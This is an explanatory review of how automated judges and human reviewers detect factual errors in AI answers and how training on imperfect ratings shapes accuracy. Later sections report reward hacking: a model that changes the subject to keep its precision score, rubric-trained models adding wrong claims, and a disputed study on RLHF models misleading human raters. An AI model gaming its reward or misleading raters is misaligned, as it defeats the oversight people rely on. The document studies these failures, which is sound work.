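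The experiment doesn't show that judges miss errors near the end of long answers. The judge had to assess the answer that followed a reasoning chain, so it would have been correct to ignore an irrelevant remark about the Earth's orbit, whereas every false statement in a biography counts. The result is still a good reason to test whether judges miss these later errors, especially as GPT-4o's own biographies were least reliable after the opening.

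The same study found that fluent reasoning could persuade weak judges to accept wrong answers. In one set of answers, 23% were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small model, accepted 58% of them when it saw only the answer and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. The reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger judge, whose acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%, apparently because it found mistakes in the reasoning.

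### Padding and extra detail

Judges can also prefer an answer just because it is longer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer added elaboration but no new facts. Three of the five judges preferred the padded versions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter versions. The judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one with the end cut off, so they did not respond to length alone.

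*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no such preference in 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions for chatbots. None had a verbosity bias above 0.011. The study used one set of instructions and one way of measuring length, and it warns against applying the result elsewhere. The two sets of scores aren't on the same scale, so comparing them doesn't measure how much judges have improved. An evaluator should test the judge and instructions they plan to use.

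Detail may sway automated judges more than padding does. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges compared answers to questions about images and tended to choose the more informative answer even when it was wrong. They were right more than 65% of the time on the original data, but always choosing the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time. On a balanced version of the data, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge can therefore reach a respectable accuracy without checking whether the details are true.

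### Planted errors in medical answers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that follow a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor". Rubrics are now common in medical tests of AI. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model answer medical questions. Another model, which could not see the rubric, then planted a single error in a copy of each answer. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change a diagnosis or treatment.

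The most common result was a tie, with the original and the altered answer receiving the same score. Farrow and colleagues count each pair in which the original scores higher as 1 and each tie as a half. The average would be 0.5 for a judge that ignored the errors and 1 for one that always noticed them. On HealthBench, a widely used set of medical questions, the average was 0.599.

These judges often missed errors because no criterion covered them. For example, if a rubric requires the answer to recommend a certain drug but doesn't specify the dose, the answer can give a dose a hundred times too high without losing points. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinical reviewers agreed they were dangerous. More specific criteria helped, but nobody can list every possible mistake in advance.

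Farrow and colleagues then tried a simplified version of SAFE on 380 of the tied pairs. Searching claim by claim exposed about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals thoroughly, so these flags could be false alarms or could point to real mistakes that o3 had made.

A judge can also notice an error and approve the text anyway. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents that looked up test results and ordered treatments in a simulated hospital system. The hardest faults to detect were reported values that contradicted the patient's record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had declared a run with this fault safe, and nine of them mentioned the contradiction. In those nine cases, the judge acted like Carla, the imaginary rater who found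 both mistakes in the Meitner biography and deducted nothing for them.

Other tests give very different detection rates. In *C2-Faith* (2026), all three judges caught 80% of the faulty steps planted in mathematical reasoning, where the preceding steps contain everything a judge needs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small Qwen model compared responses using a rubric and changed its verdict correctly in only 38% of the pairs. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn against comparing such scores across tests, since a judge may have to decide whether an answer contains any error in one test and identify the exact words that are wrong in another. A detection rate is most useful when it is measured on the kind of answers the judge will rate.

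### How to test a judge on matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a correct answer and a copy with one planted error. Because everything else is the same, any consistent difference in the verdicts must come from the error. An evaluator can run such a test as follows:

1. Collect about 50 answers of the usual length and topic, have people check every claim, and correct any mistakes. Without this step, nobody can tell whether a complaint about an original is a false alarm.
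2. Copy each answer and change one fact, keeping the length and tone the same. Use errors that a model might make, such as a nearby year, and spread them over the beginning, middle and end.
3. Make another copy of each original with a harmless change, such as different wording or a repeated sentence. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) and *BabelJudge* (2026) both include tests of this kind.
4. Give the judge each version separately, in a new conversation, and ask it to list any factual errors and quote the words concerned.
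5. Record whether it flagged each version and whether it named the planted error.
6. Repeat the test with the relevant source passages included.

Suppose a judge without sources gives these results for 50 pairs:

| | Original flagged | Original not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy flagged | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Altered copy not flagged | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The judge flagged 60% of the altered copies, which may sound like a detection rate of 60%. But it also flagged 24% of the originals, which had no errors. Ghafouri uses the difference between the two shares:

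paired discrimination = (pairs with only the altered copy flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) / all pairs

Discrimination here is (20 − 2)/50, or 0.36. A judge that flagged everything or nothing would score zero. In Ghafouri's own experiment, judges that received only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their discrimination was about zero.

The words the judge quotes show how many planted errors it found. If it flagged 30 of 50 altered copies but quoted the planted error in only 17, its detection rate is 34%. In the other 13, it objected to something that was true.

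Running the test again with sources helps separate the two causes of misses. Suppose the judge now flags 42 altered copies, including all 30 from before, and five originals. Discrimination rises to 0.74. The judge now flags 12 of the 20 altered copies it first passed, so missing evidence probably explains most of those misses. It still passes the other eight, even though the sources contain the correct fact. For these, the evaluator could try a stronger model, shorter sections or a list of claims to check one by one.

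The harmless copies show whether the judge reacts to changes that don't matter. If it flags 12 originals and 13 reworded copies, the wording probably has little effect. If it flags 25 reworded copies, it may have flagged some of the altered copies because of how they were edited. If the judge gives scores, the evaluator can count how often the original scores higher, lower or the same. If it compares two answers, the evaluator should present each pair in both orders, because some judges favour the first or second position.

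When errors are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's warnings. Suppose the judge without sources rates 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain an error. At the rates in the table, it flags 30 of the 50 bad answers and 228 of the 950 good ones, so only about 12% of its warnings are justified. If half of the answers contained an error, 71% of its warnings would be justified. Ghafouri estimated that if 1% of runs had a fault, only 25% of warnings from even the best judge in the hospital experiment would be right.

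Fifty pairs are enough to show that a judge misses most errors, but not to rank two similar judges. In the example, the 95% interval for paired discrimination runs from about 0.2 to 0.5. If the errors are spread evenly over three positions, each has only about 17, so a judge could easily seem worse at finding late errors by chance. Testing for an effect of position would take several hundred pairs. That is practical because a program can plant most of the errors, although a person still has to confirm that each altered statement is false.

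## How to set up a review that finds the errors

Reviewers miss errors mainly because they check too few claims, lack the evidence, or trust text that sounds right. A well-designed review can reduce all three problems. Whoever designs it must choose what reviewers judge, how many claims they check and in what order, what they see while checking, and who makes the final decision.

### Whole answers or separate claims

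In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) reviewed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more. People judged the long summaries in only 44 of those papers, and in 37 of the 44 they judged each summary as a whole.

They then tried both methods on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three annotators gave each summary an overall score for how faithful it was to its source. In the other, three annotators gave a yes-or-no verdict on every clause, and the share of supported clauses became the score. The table gives the typical spread (standard deviation) between annotators on a 100-point scale:

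| Summaries | Overall score | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no verdicts varies less than a single number, even if the annotators disagree about many clauses. All three annotators agreed on 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% in the biomedical ones. Different people also did the two tasks. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, because three people can overlook the same error.

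Both methods ranked the summarising systems in much the same order. Overall scores may therefore be enough for a team that only wants to know which of three models is best, but someone correcting the text needs to know which clause is wrong.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers marked false statements, irrelevant passages and omissions in answers to factual questions, using Wikipedia passages that the researchers supplied. Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback is no more expensive, which is true per question, but marking cost about four times as much per answer.

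It also produced more, including the location and type of each error and a corrected version written by the workers. Two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, although they seldom marked exactly the same words. That figure is less impressive if most sentences were correct, since two people who mark nothing always agree. The answers were also short (the reference answers averaged about 65 words), so a full-page answer would take longer to review.

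### All the claims or a sample

Checking every claim may be too expensive. Krishna and colleagues used their existing verdicts to simulate each annotator judging a different random half of the clauses. The summaries' scores stayed in nearly the same order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), but the spread between annotators grew by 30 to 40%. When annotators judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, the biomedical scores became less consistent than ordinary overall ratings.

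Checking a random half of an answer's claims is much worse for finding errors than for ranking texts. If one claim is false, the reviewer has a 50% chance of never looking at it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may fail when errors are few. The summaries they studied came from older models and contained many errors.

Several partial reviews are a less efficient way to cover an answer's claims than one full review. If three reviewers each checked a different random half of the claims, together they would cover about seven eighths of them. One reviewer who checked everything would cover all of them with two thirds of the work. The overlap between reviewers is useful for measuring disagreement, but a team that wants to find as many errors as possible should first try to cover more claims.

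### Which claims to check first

Huang and colleagues picked about 40 claims from each research report by importance and risk, rather than at random. A random sample is as likely to include the subject's middle name as the dose of a drug. They rated importance from 1, for irrelevant remarks, to 5, for claims essential to the main conclusion. For example, they suggest taking 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2. In a sample of 40, that is 16, 14, 8 and 2 claims.

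Within each level, a program makes a first check of every claim. Claims it supports have a weight of 1, and claims it doubts have a larger weight, ρ. The chance of picking a particular claim on the next draw is

its weight / total weight of the claims left at that level

Suppose a level contains 16 claims that the program marks as supported and four that it marks as doubtful. With ρ = 4, each group has a total weight of 16, so the first claim drawn has a 50% chance of being doubtful, compared with 20% in an unweighted random sample.

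The importance ratings are as open to dispute as the importance weights in scoring, and the risk weights depend on how good the program is. Without a program, an evaluator can use obscurity as a rough sign of risk.

A sample chosen this way can't be used directly to estimate an error rate, because it deliberately includes too many doubtful claims. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each result by one divided by the claim's chance of selection. It is simpler to set aside some review time for a random sample. This also lets reviewers find errors in claims that the program wrongly marked as supported, which they would otherwise rarely check.

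### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers need the source, but highlighting the relevant passages may not help much. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses in story summaries by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlighting and 92% with it, whether a program or the researchers chose the passages to highlight.

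A program's highlights did speed up annotators' work on the first five clauses of a summary, cutting the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 85. Across all clauses, the median without highlights was only 41 seconds, because the annotators had got to know the story. Giving one reviewer all the selected claims from an answer therefore saves time, at least when the claims share a source. The 93% shouldn't be expected elsewhere, because here a single document contained all the evidence, while Huang and colleagues' specialists had to search the scientific literature.

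Another option is to show reviewers a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. For part of the test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Reviewers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help.

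The help hardly changed how long reviewers took, apart from the time needed to write down more faults. The share of valid complaints was also about the same, 71% with help and 73% without. But reviewers made more complaints with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the additional faults reviewers found across the whole experiment were minor or concerned omissions, though they also found somewhat more factual errors.

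McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, repeated the idea with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but they found far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the reviewers writing fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

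CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. When people edited its comments, their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. These reviewers often deleted comments but added new ones less often, so a reviewer who starts from a list may not search much beyond it.

The same study gives some idea of what ordinary ratings miss. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its comments, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without CriticGPT's comments, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

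The 24% figure covers only the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers that were seriously flawed. Several things could explain the gap between 24% and 6%. CriticGPT may have picked out worse answers, its comments may have helped people see real problems, and some comments may have persuaded them of problems that weren't there. A critic can still be used to pick out answers for a second review. McAleese and colleagues found more real problems when they started with the answers whose criticisms scored highest on their reward model.

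### Reviewing a program's verdicts

Huang and colleagues had specialists review a program's verdict and reasons after recording their own. In each of three later rounds, the specialists saw a new program's verdicts and compared its reasons with those behind the current verdict. They changed the verdict only if the program had better evidence. They didn't know how good each program was, and the researchers told them that both the programs' verdicts and their own earlier ones contained mistakes.

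The first program was SmolAgents, a general-purpose system that can search and read websites. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier. Accuracy here is the share of the 143 hidden test claims that received a correct verdict.

| Stage | Program under review | Accuracy | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
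| Round 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Round 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Round 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The three rounds together took 34.5% of the specialists' time and removed about three quarters of their mistakes. Later rounds took less time because there were fewer conflicts and the specialists already knew the reports.

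For the first of these rounds, Huang and colleagues also report what happened to each test claim:

| Specialist at first | Program | Specialist afterwards | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

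SmolAgents corrected the specialists eight times as often as it misled them. They changed their minds in 80% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own verdict in 83% of the cases where they had been right and it was wrong. Their final verdicts were also more accurate than those of SmolAgents, which was right on only about 73% of these claims.

In the largest group of remaining mistakes, 11.2% of the claims, the reviewer and the program were both wrong. The specialists corrected none of these. When a reviewer and a program make the same mistake, their verdicts match and nothing prompts another look. The later programs probably exposed some of these mistakes by disagreeing, which is a reason to use a different program for a second round.

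The experiment had no control group that looked at the same claims again without a program, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. Most of the test claims were also false, so anything that made the specialists reject more claims would have raised their accuracy, even if they also rejected more true ones. Separate figures for true and false claims would show how much this mattered.

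A team with less time can review only some of the conflicts. Huang and colleagues replayed their data to estimate what accuracy they would have reached after three rounds by reviewing fewer conflicts in each. The estimate was 76.2% with a quarter of the conflicts reviewed, 85.3% with half, and 89.5% with three quarters, which is nearly as good as reviewing them all.

### When help becomes misplaced trust

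A similar kind of help made readers worse at judging claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). Eighty crowdworkers judged claims that other people had deliberately made hard to check. Half the claims were true. Some participants saw only the claim, while others also saw Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, or some other combination. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

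| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than people given no explanation. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed a difference. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted it.

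The results for Huang and colleagues' specialists follow the same pattern when the claims are split by whether the program was right, although the specialists appear to have done much better overall. Their percentages come from the table of six outcomes above.

| | Program right, without help → with help | Program wrong, without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, round 1 | 62% → 92% | 59% → 49% |
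| Crowdworkers with an explanation | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |

Correct verdicts from the program made both groups much more accurate, and wrong verdicts made them less accurate. The specialists improved overall partly because they resisted wrong verdicts somewhat better, but mostly because the program was right on a larger number of claims.

Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on how often the program is right. If a is the share of cases it gets right, Si and colleagues' figures imply that readers' accuracy would be 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) with an explanation and 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a) with the passages. The two are equal when a is about 70%. Readers would do better with the passages if a is lower than that, and with the explanation if it is higher. The threshold would differ for other readers and programs, and people might trust a program less if they often caught it making mistakes.

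The explanation is tempting even below the threshold because it is faster to use. Participants took 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. With both, they took 2.7 minutes and did not do significantly better than with the passages alone. Seeing arguments for both sides made people less likely to believe wrong verdicts, but also less likely to believe correct ones, because ChatGPT could write a plausible case for a false claim.

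An evaluator can test for misplaced trust by comparing the reviewers' accuracy with the program's. Si and colleagues' participants were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations, slightly less often than ChatGPT alone, so they added nothing to its verdicts. The specialists, who did add something, had recorded their own verdicts first, knew the subject and could look for evidence, and their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. No experiment has separated the effects of these advantages, but it is easy to ask reviewers for a verdict before showing them the program's. This also records every change of mind, which Huang and colleagues needed for their table of outcomes.

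These programs date from 2022 to 2025, and current ones are right more often. As a result, their help is more valuable on average, but people may be less alert to the remaining mistakes.

### Who settles disagreements

Agreement between two reviewers is useful only if they work independently. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. A second reviewer should therefore give their own verdict before seeing the first.

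When two verdicts conflict, the person who decides should compare the evidence rather than count votes. Huang and colleagues did this when verdicts from the program DeepFact-Eval differed from the labels in SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims. In 12 of 29 disputes, the evidence supplied with the label didn't support it. For the other 17, experts compared two sets of reasons without knowing which came from the program. They couldn't settle seven, and they sided with the program in four of the remaining ten. A review form should allow "unresolved" as a final verdict, because forcing a choice would hide how uncertain the evidence is.

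The evidence is less clear on how strict the rule for changing a verdict should be. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues also tried changing a verdict only when both the specialist and a second program agreed. This blocks some good changes as well as some bad ones, and it raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

### Testing the reviewers

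Reviewers need to be tested, because one who reports no errors may have read a perfect answer or missed every error. Krishna and colleagues had nine freelancers judge clauses, half of which were false, and hired the six who scored 85% or better. In an earlier trial of the same kind, crowdworkers with good approval ratings scored only 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

A hiring test doesn't show whether reviewers stay careful, so Huang and colleagues hid test claims throughout the work. These made up about a quarter of all items, which is expensive. Planted errors should also be fairly hard to find. McAleese and colleagues asked the people who planted bugs to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. If a review tool easily catches every planted error, a test of reviewers who use it will overstate how much it helps.

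As with automated judges, the test needs enough true claims and enough false ones. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%.

### What 100 hours can buy

Suppose a team has 200 answers of 50 claims each and 100 hours of reviewers' time. Two per cent of the 10,000 claims are false, which makes 200 errors. The comparison below uses these assumptions:

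- A person who reads a whole answer for 30 minutes and comments on it finds 30% of its errors, roughly what the *BMJ*'s reviewers achieved with planted weaknesses.
- Looking up one claim takes 2.5 minutes, as it did for Si and colleagues' readers with passages. It exposes 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones.
- A second reviewer spends another 2.5 minutes on every rejected claim and always reaches the right verdict.
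- A program has flagged 2,000 of the claims as risky, and these include 60% of the errors.

| Plan | Claims looked up on purpose | Errors among them | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every answer for 30 minutes | no fixed number | – | 60 |
| Look up random claims | 2,300 | 46 | 37 |
| Look up all flagged claims and 240 random others | 2,240 | 122 | 98 |

In the last plan, reviewers spend 83 hours on flagged claims, 10 on random ones and about six on second checks. They find about 60% more errors than they would by reading whole answers. Random checking does worst, because reviewers spend most of their time on true claims that nobody had reason to doubt.

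The advantage depends mainly on the share of errors the program flags. If the flagged claims contained only about 36% of the errors, the last plan would find 60 errors, no more than reading would. A team can estimate this share in advance by planting errors and counting how many the program flags. A verifier like BAFE, at seven cents per biography, would cost about $14 for all 200 answers, but a cheap verifier may miss errors in specialised reports.

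The time it takes to check each claim can change the whole plan. Krishna and colleagues' annotators took a median of 41 seconds per claim once they knew the story. At that rate, 100 hours would cover about 8,700 claims, and the order of checking would hardly matter. Huang and colleagues' specialists needed roughly 17 minutes to reach a first verdict. At that rate, 100 hours would cover only about 350 claims, fewer than two per answer, so the team would have to choose claims mainly by importance or review fewer answers.

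Reading whole answers also gives every answer a rating and can reveal omissions, which a list of flagged claims leaves out. The random checks in the last plan are too few to measure how many errors the program missed. Reviewers would expect to find about two errors in the 240 randomly checked claims, and finding two would be consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 240 errors in the 8,000 claims that the program didn't flag.

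In the last plan, having reviewers read only the program's explanations, at one minute per claim, would save 50 hours on the flagged claims. However, 1,880 of those 2,000 claims are true, so the program is wrong about them. If reviewers accepted wrong explanations as often as Si and colleagues' participants did, they would reject about 1,200 true claims, compared with about 40 if they looked up the evidence.

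## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

When a rater misses an error and a company trains a model on the ratings, the oversight can affect everything the model writes afterwards, not just the answer that was rated.

Suppose a rater adds v points for every apparent detail in an answer and subtracts c points for every error they find. A new claim is false with probability e, and the rater finds a false claim with probability d. Adding the claim changes the expected rating by

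v − e × d × c

so it pays whenever v is greater than e·d·c. Let e be 0.2, and let an error cost six times as much as a detail earns (c = 6v). With a rater who finds 30% of errors, the average deduction is 0.36v, so the claim gains 0.64v. With a rater who finds them all, the deduction is 1.2v and the claim loses 0.2v. The break-even point is a detection rate of about 0.83, which is higher than either Huang and colleagues' specialists or the *BMJ*'s reviewers achieved on planted errors when they worked without help.

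The same formula gives the riskiest claim worth adding, and the penalty that would deter a claim with e = 0.2:

| Detection rate | A claim pays if its chance of being false is below | Penalty at which a claim with e = 0.2 stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 17v |
| 50% | 33% | 10v |
| 83% | 20% | 6v |
| 100% | 17% | 5v |

At a detection rate of 30%, even a claim that is more likely to be false than true can raise the expected rating.

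This calculation is an illustration, not a measured model of how people rate. Raters don't add up points this way, further details probably add less to the rating as an answer gets longer, and raters find some kinds of error far more often than others. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so if confident guesses score well on average, they become more common, whether or not the model can predict what raters will overlook.

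### Accuracy after training for overall quality

Chatbots usually go through two training steps after they have learned from general text. They first imitate answers that people have written, then learn from preferences between their own answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured accuracy after each step. They trained a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, had it write 183 biographies and checked the claims with FActScore:

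| Stage | Supported claims per biography | Unsupported claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After imitating human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After learning from preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

On general requests, GPT-4 Turbo chose the preference-trained model's answers over those from the previous training stage 73% of the time. But preference training also made the biographies 22% longer, and about 70% of the additional claims were unsupported.

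The extra detail did less harm on 141 other knowledge questions, where preference training added about seven supported claims per answer and only one unsupported claim. The calculation would predict this difference, since more detail mainly adds errors where the model's next claim is likely to be false.

Training a model to imitate human answers added even more unsupported claims than preference training did. Lin and colleagues suspect that human answers contain facts the model never learned, so imitating them trains it to make claims without that knowledge. In a trial with a smaller Llama model, they built pairs of biographies in which the preferred one came from a model with access to retrieved documents and the rejected one came from a model without it. The preferred biographies were clearly more accurate, yet training on these pairs cut the model's FActScore from 36% to 24%. Even raters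 who catch every error could therefore make a model less accurate if they prefer answers that depend on facts it hasn't learned.

The preferences in the main experiment came from the model's ratings of its own answers, not from people. Amatya and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, also using the model's own ratings, and preference training lowered the biography score from 53.9% to 51.6%. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a separate language model to rate overall quality from 0 to 10. After they trained a small Qwen3 model on these ratings, the share of unsupported claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. Correcting the factual error in one sample answer raised that answer's rating by only 0.1.

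A detailed rubric can have a similar effect if it mostly rewards answers for including things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rubrics for medical and science questions. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. They trained a Qwen model on the medical rubrics, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points while factual correctness fell by 0.9. The trained model's answers were also longer and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these correlations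 don't prove that the rubric's balance was the cause.

Accuracy can also fall after training that doesn't use quality ratings. Reasoning models learn largely from mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the result. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* compared two reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training, using six sets of questions that call for long answers. DeepSeek-R1's precision was 45%, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ's was 38%, compared with 51% for Qwen 2.5. A drop in accuracy after training therefore doesn't by itself show that raters missed errors.

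Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people with a few minutes per answer approved more wrong answers after the model had been trained on preferences. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. Many of the questions were about a long story, which the reward model never received. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive, but hardly for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the whole story and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. They tested only one of the three original settings and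 did not repeat the human evaluation, so the original finding is now doubtful but not refuted.

None of these experiments shows that a model aims to have its errors overlooked. A model that has only learned to write longer answers with more obscure details will also make more mistakes that raters miss. Evidence of such an aim would have to be more specific, such as a model stating the same fact correctly when it expects a check and incorrectly when it doesn't.

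The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the detection rate. A direct test would have two groups rate the same pairs of answers, with only one group given a list of the errors, and then train a separate model on each group's ratings. If the calculation is roughly right, the model trained on the better-informed group's ratings should make fewer risky claims.

### Rewarding claims that pass a check

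One remedy is to correct the preferences before training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, 2026) labels each answer as factual or not and reverses the preference in any pair where raters chose the less factual answer. Training also puts more weight on pairs where one answer is factual and the other isn't. The method reduced hallucinations in seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. However, a single label per answer doesn't record how many errors the answer contains.

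Developers can also reward verified claims directly. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes how researchers at Meta did this with a small Llama model. The model writes several answers to each question, VeriScore checks them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 if it doesn't. λ is the weight given to detail and μ the weight given to overall quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

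The team added the last two terms because precision alone was easy to exploit. In early experiments, the model learned to write much shorter answers. It could also keep its precision high by changing the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers then compared versions of the reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to the original model's.

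| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

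The model rewarded for precision and detail but not quality had the best accuracy figures and the worst win rate, because it added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The team used the version without the reward for detail as its main model.

In this comparison, "precision only" did not make the answers less detailed. The 1 in F/(T + 1), which prevents division by zero, may be part of the reason. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5, while an answer with 20 claims scores 0.95.

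The first term also deters guessing much more than an inattentive rater would. Adding a claim that is true with probability q raises the expected value of F/(T + 1) only if q is greater than the current value. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.86, so another claim needs more than an 86% chance of being true to raise the score. Including the detail term at λ = 0.1 lowers this threshold to 77%. For the hypothetical rater who found 30% of errors, the threshold was 44%.

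Such training takes a lot of computing power because the verifier has to check every practice answer. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so checking four answers to each of 4,000 questions one at a time would take 22 days. The Meta team ran many steps in parallel, which cut this to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. The checking used 32 H100s, which are powerful AI processors, and the training used another 40. The team did not have people check the final answers because of the cost, which Min and colleagues had put at about $4 per answer.

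### Rewarding only answers without errors

Chen and colleagues propose a simpler reward. A verifier receives the whole answer together with retrieved web passages and looks for contradictions:

reward = 1 if it finds no contradiction, and 0 if it finds any

An answer that admits ignorance also gets a score of 1. The verifier reads each answer once and doesn't split it into claims, so it checks two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. Chen and colleagues ran it on eight H100s and saved time by collecting up to ten web pages for each question in advance.

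The table compares this reward with two others for the same Qwen3 model. The last column comes from Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts the win rate for length.

| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were unsupported. The comparison may be unfair to Meta's method because Chen and colleagues don't mention a term for relevance or quality in their VeriScore reward.

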